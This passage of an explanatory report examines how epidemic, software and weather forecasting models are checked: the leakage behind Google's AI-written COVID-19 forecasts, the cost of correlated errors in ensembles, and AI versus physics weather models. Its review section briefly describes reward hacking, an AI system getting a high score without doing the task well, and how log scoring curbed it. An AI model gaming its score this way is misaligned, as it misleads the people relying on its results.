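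Much of the knowledge in the programs came from human forecasters. Google's team gave ERA short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub, and ERA's versions scored better than six of the originals. The team then asked for hybrids of pairs of models, and 11 of the 26 hybrids scored better than both models they combined. The two models that appeared most often in the best hybrids were simple. One uses historical averages for the time of year, and the other projects forward from the last six weeks.

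### The reported 11% improvement

The main COVID-19 test was retrospective and covered the 2024/25 season. Google's team ran a new search for every two weeks of the season. Each search chose a program by its performance over six weeks, and the team then tested it on the weeks that followed. This guards against choosing a program because it happens to fit the test weeks. The forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, an improvement of 11%.

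The team also disclosed in the methods section that it had used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025, for the whole season, ignoring any differences from the data available on each forecast date.

Those differences can be large. Hospitals report late and reclassify some patients, so the newest count is usually the least reliable. In one weekly update, CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* listed more than 30 states and territories, including California, New York and Texas, where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week.

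Suppose a state reports 60 admissions for one week and later corrects the figure to 100, and the following week has 105. A team forecasting in real time has only the first figure and will probably predict far too few. A program that uses the corrected file starts from 100 and can come close just by predicting little change. The program has no data from later weeks, but it has information about the current week that nobody had at the time. Forecasters call this information leakage.

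### Where the improvement came from

Johannes Bracher of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Sebastian Funk of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine suspected this had happened. At their request, Google's team shared its forecasts, which they compared with the ensemble's. Bracher and Funk (2026) reported the results in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*.

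One clue was that the forecasts dated December 28, 2024, accounted for 28% of Google's total advantage. Holiday data are especially prone to later correction. Bracher and Funk found another clue in the nine forecasts, out of 1,430, for which the latest count later changed by the most admissions. Google's average score on these was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. These nine forecasts produced 20% of the advantage.

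They then sorted all the forecasts by how much the latest count eventually changed. In the table, a ratio of 1 means Google and the ensemble did equally well, and a ratio below 1 means Google did better.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's score ÷ ensemble's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
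| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data barely changed, Google had no advantage. Sorting by the change in the number of admissions instead of the percentage change gave a similar pattern, with a ratio of 1.01 where the count changed by at most one and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25. Bracher and Funk concluded that leakage explained virtually all of the gain, but that matching the CDC ensemble was still impressive.

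The evidence that leakage explains Google's advantage is strong but not conclusive. Google kept an advantage of 5% to 10% in the middle rows, and the conclusion holds only if leakage explains that too. Weeks with stable data might also be easy to forecast, so that no model can do much better than another. Rerunning ERA on data snapshots from each forecast date would settle the question. The rerun should also include the hybrids and the rewritten hub models, because Google's team tested them on the same corrected data.

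Bracher and Funk offered to link any reply from Google's team to their manuscript. They have not linked one so far, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere.

### Why the referees did not catch it

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. None of the referees raised data revisions. The first said that public health was outside the reviewers' expertise. The seventh, whom Google's team called a domain expert, came closest by asking for plots of the actual forecasts, out of concern that a program could score well in a quiet period by always predicting a low number.

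Google's team added the plots the referee had asked for and took them as confirmation that the programs forecast better. Bracher and Funk later found signs of the leak in those same plots. In Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started from a different level than the corrected data just before them, as they would if the forecasters had been using different numbers.

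Another referee warned about reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to get a high score without doing the task well. Google's team answered that people could examine every line of the code and that the system never saw the test scores. These are sensible precautions, but neither could have exposed this error, because it was in the data file. Even readable programs without bugs could still produce misleading results from that file.

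Several referees also objected that they could not get the search system's code, and one still considered the released version inadequate after the second round of review. Their complaint was fair, since nobody could repeat the full experiment without the code. But Bracher and Funk found the leak without running ERA, using only the forecasts and the right historical data.

### The 2025/26 season

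For the next winter, Google entered the hubs as an ordinary competitor. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes this prospective test. Google's system wrote a varied set of models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and the team combined them into ensembles. These consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles, even for RSV, where the system had little past data.

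This time Google had to file its forecasts before later corrections existed, so it could not benefit from them. Public records confirm that it met this requirement. CDC (2026) included Google's flu forecasts with those of other teams in its February 21 sheet. *Recent scores* (2026), from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, tracked Google's COVID-19 entry during the season.

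Google's ensembles had the best season-average scores for all three viruses, according to Dorfman and Brenner (2026) in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. Bracher and Funk, who had no stake in Google's success, also reported that the model ranked first on the leaderboard for all three. The CDC then published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on September 30. That day, Shamsi (2026) wrote in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that the CDC had named Google's model the best at forecasting flu admissions.

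This success should be judged separately from the earlier erroneous claim, because Google had changed the method substantially. In 2024/25 it selected a single program for each period, and in 2025/26 it combined several. It had also stopped writing new code every two weeks and instead looked for programs that would work all season. Bracher and Funk add that the ranking of models can shift a lot from one season to the next.

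In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented the reward hacking that the referee had warned about. A likely reason is that on the ordinary scale an error of 100 admissions counts as much in Texas as in Vermont, so a program can improve its average by concentrating on a few large states. A log scale measures errors relative to each state's admissions. The team also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

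A model that forecasts well for one season has mostly not been tested in the hardest conditions. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024) evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. These forecasts were of cases, which may be harder to predict than hospital admissions. Still, hospitals most need a warning when a wave is growing, and a season-long average can hide failures at that point.

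The benchmark may also become less independent of the models it tests. The hub builds its ensemble from the teams' submissions, so a successful AI entry can become part of the forecast that later AI entries compete against. If many teams adopt similar AI-written programs, the ensemble's members may start to make the same mistakes.

### What the outside check needed

Bracher and Funk depended on records other people had kept. The hub had stored every team's forecasts as filed, and archives of past data let them recover each count as it stood on a given day. Without those archives, only the corrected file would have been left, and the ensemble's forecasts would simply have looked poor.

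They also needed Google's cooperation. Google's team shared its forecasts when asked, and the files are now public. If Google had refused, the suspicious December result would have remained only a hint. Bracher and Funk also published their analysis code, so others can check the reanalysis.

They knew from experience where to look. Germany ran its own hub in 2024/25, and *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026), co-written by a member of Bracher's research group in Heidelberg, describes the same difficulty. Because health authorities later revised every indicator that the German teams forecast, the teams added a "nowcasting" step, which estimates what the latest count will be once late reports arrive. Even so, Christmas reporting pushed some models' estimates too high in early January. Forecasters who have dealt with this in their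 own models are likely to be suspicious of another model that does unusually well at Christmas.

None of this took much computing power. The main limit was time. Google first released its paper in the fall of 2025, and the reanalysis did not appear until the following year, too late for an agency that had to act on one of the forecasts within a week. Bracher and Funk recommend prospective tests as the default, because later corrections to the data can badly bias a retrospective comparison. When a study has to be retrospective, they call for carefully reconstructing the data available at the time. They note that retrospective studies built on hub archives regularly fail to do this.

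### Projections behind lockdown decisions

A weekly forecast can help a hospital decide how many nurses to schedule, but a government considering a lockdown needs to know what would happen over several months with and without one. For this, modelers produce scenario projections, which are conditional on stated assumptions about policy, vaccination, immunity and behavior.

Nobody can score these projections the way the hubs score forecasts, because only one policy is adopted and the projections for the others have no outcome to be compared with. Even the scenario for the adopted policy rarely matches events exactly. If a model assumes that schools close in March but they close in April, an inaccurate projection may reflect the wrong assumption, a bad model or both. A frightening projection can also lead people to change their behavior, which makes the projection look wrong.

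The outside checks of CovidSim, the Imperial College simulation from the first section, show what kinds of checking are still possible. They came too late to inform Britain's lockdown decision because the team published the code only after the lockdown began. The sensitivity study by Wouter Edeling and colleagues was more useful to decision makers than Eglen's rerun because it identified the few inputs that most needed better evidence. Neither study could show how many people would have died without a lockdown.

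Researchers later found that CovidSim would have done well with a higher R0, which suggests that the model's structure was sound enough to be useful. But they chose that value when they already knew how the epidemic had gone, so the result is weaker evidence that the model could have predicted it.

Seasonal outlooks fall between weekly forecasts and scenarios. In August 2025, the CDC expected the combined winter peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20% of the previous year's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak was within that range but that the individual diseases had not behaved as experts expected. Errors for individual diseases can cancel out in a combined total. With only one outlook a year, it would also take a long time to learn whether accurate outlooks were due to skill or luck.

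ERA's success has limited relevance to the largest decisions, because ERA improves programs by optimizing a score and scenario projections have no comparable score. The best evidence for AI-written epidemic models therefore concerns hospital demand over the next few weeks. For a lockdown decision, officials still have to compare several models under the same assumptions, test which inputs matter and ask whether the assumptions are believable.

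### Agents that carry out whole analyses

AI systems have started to produce scenario models too. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) presents AI agents that consult epidemiology textbooks while designing a model's structure, meaning the groups people belong to (such as susceptible, infected or recovered) and the ways they move between them. The tests use 19 rounds from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, where teams project outcomes under shared assumptions. One advantage of such a model is that an epidemiologist can inspect the diagram and object to a missing group or an impossible path.

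Other agents go from a question to a finished paper. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a system that reviews the literature, derives equations, runs simulations, analyzes the results and writes a manuscript, at an average cost of about $1.57 per study. Its developers used both human experts and a language model to judge the output. At that price, an agency could easily order a second analysis of any projection. But analyses from the same language model are not independent, because an error in the model could affect all of them.

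Language models also create a form of leakage that data snapshots cannot prevent. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to simulate how people would change their contacts as an epidemic developed. The study tested four-week forecasts from 13 starting dates in the autumn of 2020, a period that included a second national lockdown. It withheld later hospital admissions and treated future policy as unknown. However, GPT-4o mini learned from text written long after 2020, so it may have absorbed how that autumn turned out.

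The same caution applies to outbreak warnings. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an agent platform that chooses among many forecasting models for each task. In one case study, it used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four weeks of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, and detected the rise before the official notice. That early warning would be valuable if officials had the same counts at the time. If the counts included cases that doctors reported later, the early signal could have come from those corrections, as in the ERA study. Developers can avoid this problem by filing an agent's forecasts on a public hub before the outbreak season starts, as Google did in 2025.

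## How much does a second model help when both make the same mistakes?

An agency that doubts a forecast can ask another team for a second one. If the two teams' errors are unrelated, averaging the forecasts cuts the typical error by almost 30%. If the errors mostly rise and fall together, the second forecast adds little accuracy and a twentieth adds almost none. Researchers in epidemic forecasting, software engineering and climate science have found that separately built models go wrong together much more often than they would if their errors were independent.

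### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose N models forecast the same quantity. Each is unbiased, so its errors average zero over many forecasts, and each has the same error variance σ² (the average squared error). Every pair of models has the same error correlation ρ, which is 0 when their errors have no linear relation and 1 when their errors are always identical.

The error of the average forecast is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance contains N terms of σ², one for each model, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair:

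Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Only the second part shrinks as N grows. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, levels off at σ√ρ.

With N fully independent models the variance would be σ²/N. Asking how many independent models would do as well as the correlated ones gives the effective number:

Effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent models can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand models reduces error slightly less than averaging two independent ones. The middle columns of the table give the typical error of the average as a percentage of a single model's typical error.

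| Error correlation ρ | 2 models | 5 models | 28 models | Unlimited models | Effective number out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 45% | 19% | 0% | 28 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 89% | 82% | 78% | 77% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 1.1 |

An official may want to use the second model as a check instead of averaging the two forecasts. The column for two models also covers this case. If the errors are normally distributed and the two forecasts agree exactly, the typical error of either one falls to the percentage in that column. At a correlation of 0.9, exact agreement therefore lowers the expected error by only 3%. The gap between the two forecasts has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so models with highly correlated errors seldom disagree by much, even when both are badly wrong.

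All of this assumes the models are unbiased. If every model runs too low by an average amount b, the mean squared error of their average is b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N], and adding models does not reduce b². For example, if river models each run 300 cubic meters per second too low, with a further scatter of 400, one model's typical error is 500. Averaging two models with unrelated scatter reduces it to 412, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 300.

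The usual correlation coefficient does not detect this kind of error because it measures each model's errors relative to their own average. If two models' estimates are both 300 too low on average, their errors can still have a correlation of zero. Detecting the fault would require comparing the estimates with river gauge readings.

### Twenty-eight COVID-19 models

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) applied this reasoning to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It compared each model's error with that of a naive baseline that projects the latest observation forward. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the median error of 28 models was 0.87 times the baseline's. The ensemble's error was 0.66 times the baseline's and the best single model's was 0.67 times, so combining dozens of teams' work gained almost no accuracy over the best model alone.

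To show how much the hub was losing, Dudley and Eisenberg imagined 28 much weaker models, each scoring 0.95, with independent errors. That ensemble would score 0.95 ÷ √28, or about 0.18, because averaging N independent forecasts divides the error variance by N and so divides the typical error by √N. They state the variance rule but mistakenly divide the score itself by 28, which gives about 0.03, or nearly perfect. Their main point stands, because 0.18 is still far better than 0.66.

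The correct formula can also be run backward to estimate the correlation from the scores:

(0.66 ÷ 0.87)² = 0.576 = ρ + (1 − ρ)/28, which gives ρ ≈ 0.56

At that correlation, the 28 models were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Dudley and Eisenberg measured the correlation directly from past errors and found a similar average, about 0.60.

The match is partly luck. The scores come from forecasts of deaths, while the measured correlation comes from forecasts of cases, over a different period and for a selected group of models. The formula also assumes equally good models, but the best one was far better than the median. Any bias the models shared would also have raised the ensemble's error, and the calculation wrongly counts that increase as correlation. So 1.7 is a rough figure, but the true number could hardly be near 28, because even ten independent models of median quality would have brought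 the ensemble to about 0.28.

The average correlation also obscures groups of models that are nearly duplicates. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into four groups by their errors, the average correlation within groups was 0.91. When they loosened the entry rules to admit up to 58 models and used 20 groups, the first group still held 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 are worth about 1.15 independent models. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the similarity to a narrow range of methods, the same few data sources (mostly counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths) and a scoring system that rewards each team for its own accuracy rather than for what it adds to the others.

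An ensemble can still be worth having when its members are similar, because nobody knows in advance which member will do best. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that the CDC's flu ensemble ranked second in one season and fifth in the next. But it did at least as well as the baseline in 47 states and territories in the first season and all 52 in the second, more than any single model in either season, so it protected users from picking a model that failed in their state.

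The ensemble gave much less protection against a mistake that most teams shared. Flu admissions rose sharply in late 2022. In the worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of places. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the worst figure was 15%.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safe through N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority result. If failures are independent and each version fails once in a thousand uses, two versions should fail together once in a million.

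In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

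Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

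Many of the shared mistakes were errors of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds the numbers. Every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so coming from the same university did not explain the overlap. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

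Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment tested a casual classroom process. They argued that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before the programs ran. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. That study is the better answer, because it used a development method close to the one their critics favored and still rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

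Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that programs that fail on the same input do no harm unless they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce a majority result has failed anyway. That is right for a missile interceptor, which has to act within seconds. But Joseph has a point when people are checking an estimate, because if two wrong numbers differ, the checkers at least know that something needs investigating.

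Knight and Leveson's figures show that redundancy still helps a lot. A vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems need.

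Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 language models from several companies as the programmers, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million trials. The other 21 often failed together, on 429 inputs instead of the expected 115. Among the 158 pairs of failing programs from different coding agents, 87 pairs had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

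Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the method. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures on their own, so voting improved on them less. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because two of their members shared the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

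### The family tree of climate models

Students who have never met can make the same mistake in geometry. Many climate models contain the same code, which is a more direct cause of shared errors.

Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, averaged larger and larger groups of models and compared the results with observed surface temperatures. The typical local error fell noticeably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. Even with an unlimited number of models of the same quality, about half of the original error would remain. Since the remaining error is σ√ρ, where σ is a single model's typical error and ρ is the correlation between models' errors, this implies a correlation of about 0.25. Averaging any number of such models would therefore reduce the error no more than averaging four independent ones.

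Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, reached a similar number with a different method. They compared the error maps of 24 models for 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud and temperature, and found three to four effective models. When they removed the error pattern common to all the models before the comparison, the number rose to between 7.5 and 9. The lower figure matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the models' average, because that average still contains the common error.

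Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the origins of climate models' code. Modeling centers often copy an existing model, develop it further and rename it. Few publish their source code, so a user may reasonably assume that two models with different names are unrelated. Kuma and colleagues reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models from papers and online records, and a 2023 presentation of the work (Kuma et al.) sorts them into 12 main families.

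Outsiders can find some of these relationships without seeing any code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by patterns in their simulated temperature or rainfall. Models from the same institution fell into the same groups, as did models with a common atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

However, good models should agree wherever observations have settled the science, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. Two models lose no useful independence by solving the same well-tested equations for moving air. Shared methods are a problem for processes that scientists still have to approximate, because two modeling centers may have copied the same guess. Correlating the models' errors is therefore a better test of independence than comparing their outputs, since two accurate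 models can have similar outputs and still make unrelated errors.

### Choosing models that differ

An agency can build an error-correlation table from past forecasts. For each pair of models, it finds the dates on which both forecast the same quantity, subtracts the outcome from each forecast, and calculates the correlation between the two models' errors. Dudley and Eisenberg want forecast hubs to publish such tables. They warn that the correlations change over time and recommend recalculating them over a moving window. A separate table for periods of rapid change would be especially useful, because models whose errors differ in quiet weeks may all miss the same surge.

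With the table, the agency can group similar models before averaging. Suppose an ensemble has nine copies of one model and one independent model of equal quality. In a plain average, the copies have 90% of the weight, and the typical error is 91% of a single model's. If the agency averages the nine copies first and then averages the result with the tenth model, the typical error falls to 71% of a single model's.

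When there is no good record of the models' errors, Abramowitz and colleagues suggest a simpler rule of using one model per institution. Someone still has to remove near-copies submitted by different institutions, and to keep several models from one institution if they really differ. The rule will work less well as institutions share more code.

Agencies can also score what each model adds by recalculating the ensemble without it. A near-copy of a good model gets almost no credit, which is usually right. But if the ensemble contains two copies of a uniquely valuable model, both score low, because removing either one changes little. Agencies can avoid this by removing whole model families as well as single models.

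Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing models. Abramowitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which choosing climate models only by performance sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random. Knutti and colleagues found that a few good models beat the full average, but they used the same temperature data to pick the models and to score them. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, looked at prediction instead and found no evidence that any subset was significantly more accurate than the whole ensemble. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, also describes research in which choosing models for one variable worsened the estimates of others and made the stated uncertainty too narrow. An agency should test the models it chooses on data it did not use to choose them.

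### When a weaker model earns its place

Selecting for difference has a cost, because the most different model available is often not the most accurate. Two unbiased models show where the limit lies. Let r be the second model's typical error divided by the first's. A plain average of the two beats the first model alone only if

r < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

If the agency knows the best weights and can give the weaker model less influence, the limit rises to 1/ρ.

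| Error correlation ρ | Largest r that helps a plain average | Largest r that helps with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

A model with errors 40% larger than the best model's is worth including in a plain average if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6.

Dudley and Eisenberg set a different minimum standard, that a model must beat the naive baseline, however original it is. This is sensible, but their own figures show that meeting it doesn't ensure that a model will improve a plain average. Their best COVID-19 model scored 0.67, and the median score was 0.87. If the errors of the best model and a median one had a correlation of 0.6 and otherwise followed the same pattern, a plain average of the two would score about 0.69, worse than the best model alone, even though the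 weaker model clearly beats the baseline. Giving the weaker model a weight of 20% would lower the score to about 0.655. If the correlation were only 0.3, even the plain average would score 0.62.

The best weights are hard to know because agencies have to estimate them from a few seasons of errors. Kuma and colleagues warn that rewarding diversity can give outliers too much influence. A model may differ from the others because it uses better information, such as measurements of virus in wastewater, or because it has a bug. Agencies can't tell which from the correlation table alone.

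Using a weak model as a check also wastes staff time. If its errors are independent of the main model's but twice as large, they account for four-fifths of the variance in the gap between the two forecasts. Most large disagreements would then come from the weak model's errors, so staff would mostly investigate false alarms.

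## What does weather forecasting show about running AI and physics models together?

Weather services run learned models and physics-based models side by side every day and find out within days which was right, so they know much more about how the two kinds of model fail than people who forecast epidemics or asteroid impacts do. The learned models are now often more accurate. But most of them depend on a physics-based model for their training and starting conditions, so comparing the two is a weaker check than comparing independent models would be.

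### Where the two kinds of model connect

A forecast begins with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. These are patchy and contain errors, while a model needs a temperature, wind and humidity for every point on its grid. Data assimilation fills the gaps by comparing a recent short forecast from a physics-based model with the new observations and finding the atmospheric state that best fits both. This state, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, fits observations from a period of several hours instead of a single moment.

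ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), then computes the weather forward from that state. Learned models replace only this last step. AIFS, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, which extends the forecast to days.

| Step | Physics-based forecast | Typical learned forecast |
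|---|---|---|
| Observations | Satellites, balloons, aircraft, stations | The same |
| Starting state | Data assimilation with a physics-based model | The same |
| Forecast | Equations for air, heat and moisture | Neural network |
| Scoring | Later analyses or station readings | The same |

The training data come from the same source. Developers usually train these networks on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by feeding old observations into a 2016 version of the IFS. Some then fine-tune the network (train it further) on recent analyses so that it works well with the starting states it will receive in daily use.

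### A better starting state made some forecasts worse

Before ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, its staff tested how the change would affect the learned models they ran from IFS analyses (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). For January 21 to March 20, they compared forecasts started from the old version's analysis with forecasts started from the new version's.

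| Model | Developer | Effect of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | ECMWF | Better |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | Little change |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia | Little change |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Worse |
| Aurora | Microsoft | Worse |
| AIFS v1.1 | ECMWF | Worse |

According to ECMWF, the new analysis was more accurate than the old one, so three models did worse with better input. All three had been fine-tuned, unlike the two unaffected models. If the old analysis were always half a degree too cold over sea ice, a network fine-tuned on it would learn what weather usually follows those readings. Once an upgrade removed the error, the network would treat the correct temperature as unusually warm. Something like this may have happened to GraphCast, whose six-day forecasts became colder over northeastern Europe and Russia. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that a change in how the IFS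 handles sea ice could be the reason.

The test covered only one winter, and the team scored upper-air forecasts against the analysis from the matching version, so the reference changed along with the starting state. But they scored surface forecasts against station reports and saw a similar, though noisier, pattern.

ECMWF repaired its own model by fine-tuning AIFS v2 on data that included trial analyses from the new IFS, and both systems went live on May 12. It expects most future IFS upgrades to require a new AIFS too. ECMWF stopped running the four outside models. Besides the damage to GraphCast and Aurora, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give three reasons: Aurora and Pangu-Weather do not forecast rain, the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet have moved on to newer models, and the German, Canadian and US weather services now publish learned forecasts of their own.

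An agency that ran GraphCast itself from ECMWF's open data could have seen its forecasts get worse that month without changing any code, and inspecting the model would not have shown why. The same link weakens AIFS as a check on the IFS. If a faulty satellite feed distorts the analysis, both forecasts start from the same inaccurate estimate of the atmosphere, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the fault.

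Using another country's model helps with only some of these problems. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says it built its learned model, AIGFS, from GraphCast and fine-tuned it partly on NOAA's own analyses. An error in ECMWF's current analysis should therefore affect AIGFS less, but a weakness in GraphCast's design could affect it too.

### Storms missing from the training data

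A physics-based model can compute a storm stronger than any on record because its equations still apply. A learned model is trained only on past weather. To test whether it can extrapolate, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data.

The researchers removed from the training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. (Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centers.) This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. They also made two versions that excluded strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained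 five networks on each of these datasets and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained on the full data and the control data forecast the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, while the Category 5 storms in the test all fell below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm.

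Those networks scored about as well as the others on everyday global weather, so a forecasting center that watched only its routine scores would have had no warning of the failure.

The networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better at forecasting strong storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on everything. So a storm that is unprecedented for one coast may still resemble storms in a model's training data. Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model and one kind of weather, but they expect other models to have the same problem because developers train them similarly.

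### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real record-breaking weather instead of altering the training data. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each month at each land point on a global grid, then collected the cases that broke these records in 2018 and 2020. The 2020 set alone has 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heat wave can set records at thousands of neighboring points.

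GraphCast and FuXi, a similar Chinese model, generally beat HRES, the high-resolution run of the IFS, across all weather in 2020, but HRES beat every learned model on the record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin.

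Zhang and colleagues also report that the learned models tend to fail on the same events, which would make one a poor check on another. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they correlated the models' forecasts of whether a record would be broken, not the models' errors, and the forecasts of two accurate models would also correlate.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute the broader conclusion. The models in the 2025 comparison each give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimize squared error. Suppose the record for a town is 40°C, and tomorrow will be either 36°C or 42°C with equal probability. A forecast of 39°C has an average squared error of 9, while a forecast of 42°C has one of 18. Training therefore favors 39°C, which is below the record. Anyone who checks only the days that reached 42°C will find the model 3 degrees too low, even though 39°C was the best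 single forecast by squared error. An ensemble avoids this by giving a 50% chance of a record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind's line of models with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included an IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw model output.

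| Ensemble | Improvement over raw IFS in predicting whether a heat record falls, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected IFS missed as few records as the learned systems, but it raised more false alarms, predicting records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. Station readings supported the overall ranking.

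*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year, up to ten days ahead. They beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records in almost every comparison. Their lead grew for more extreme heat records but shrank for more extreme wind records.

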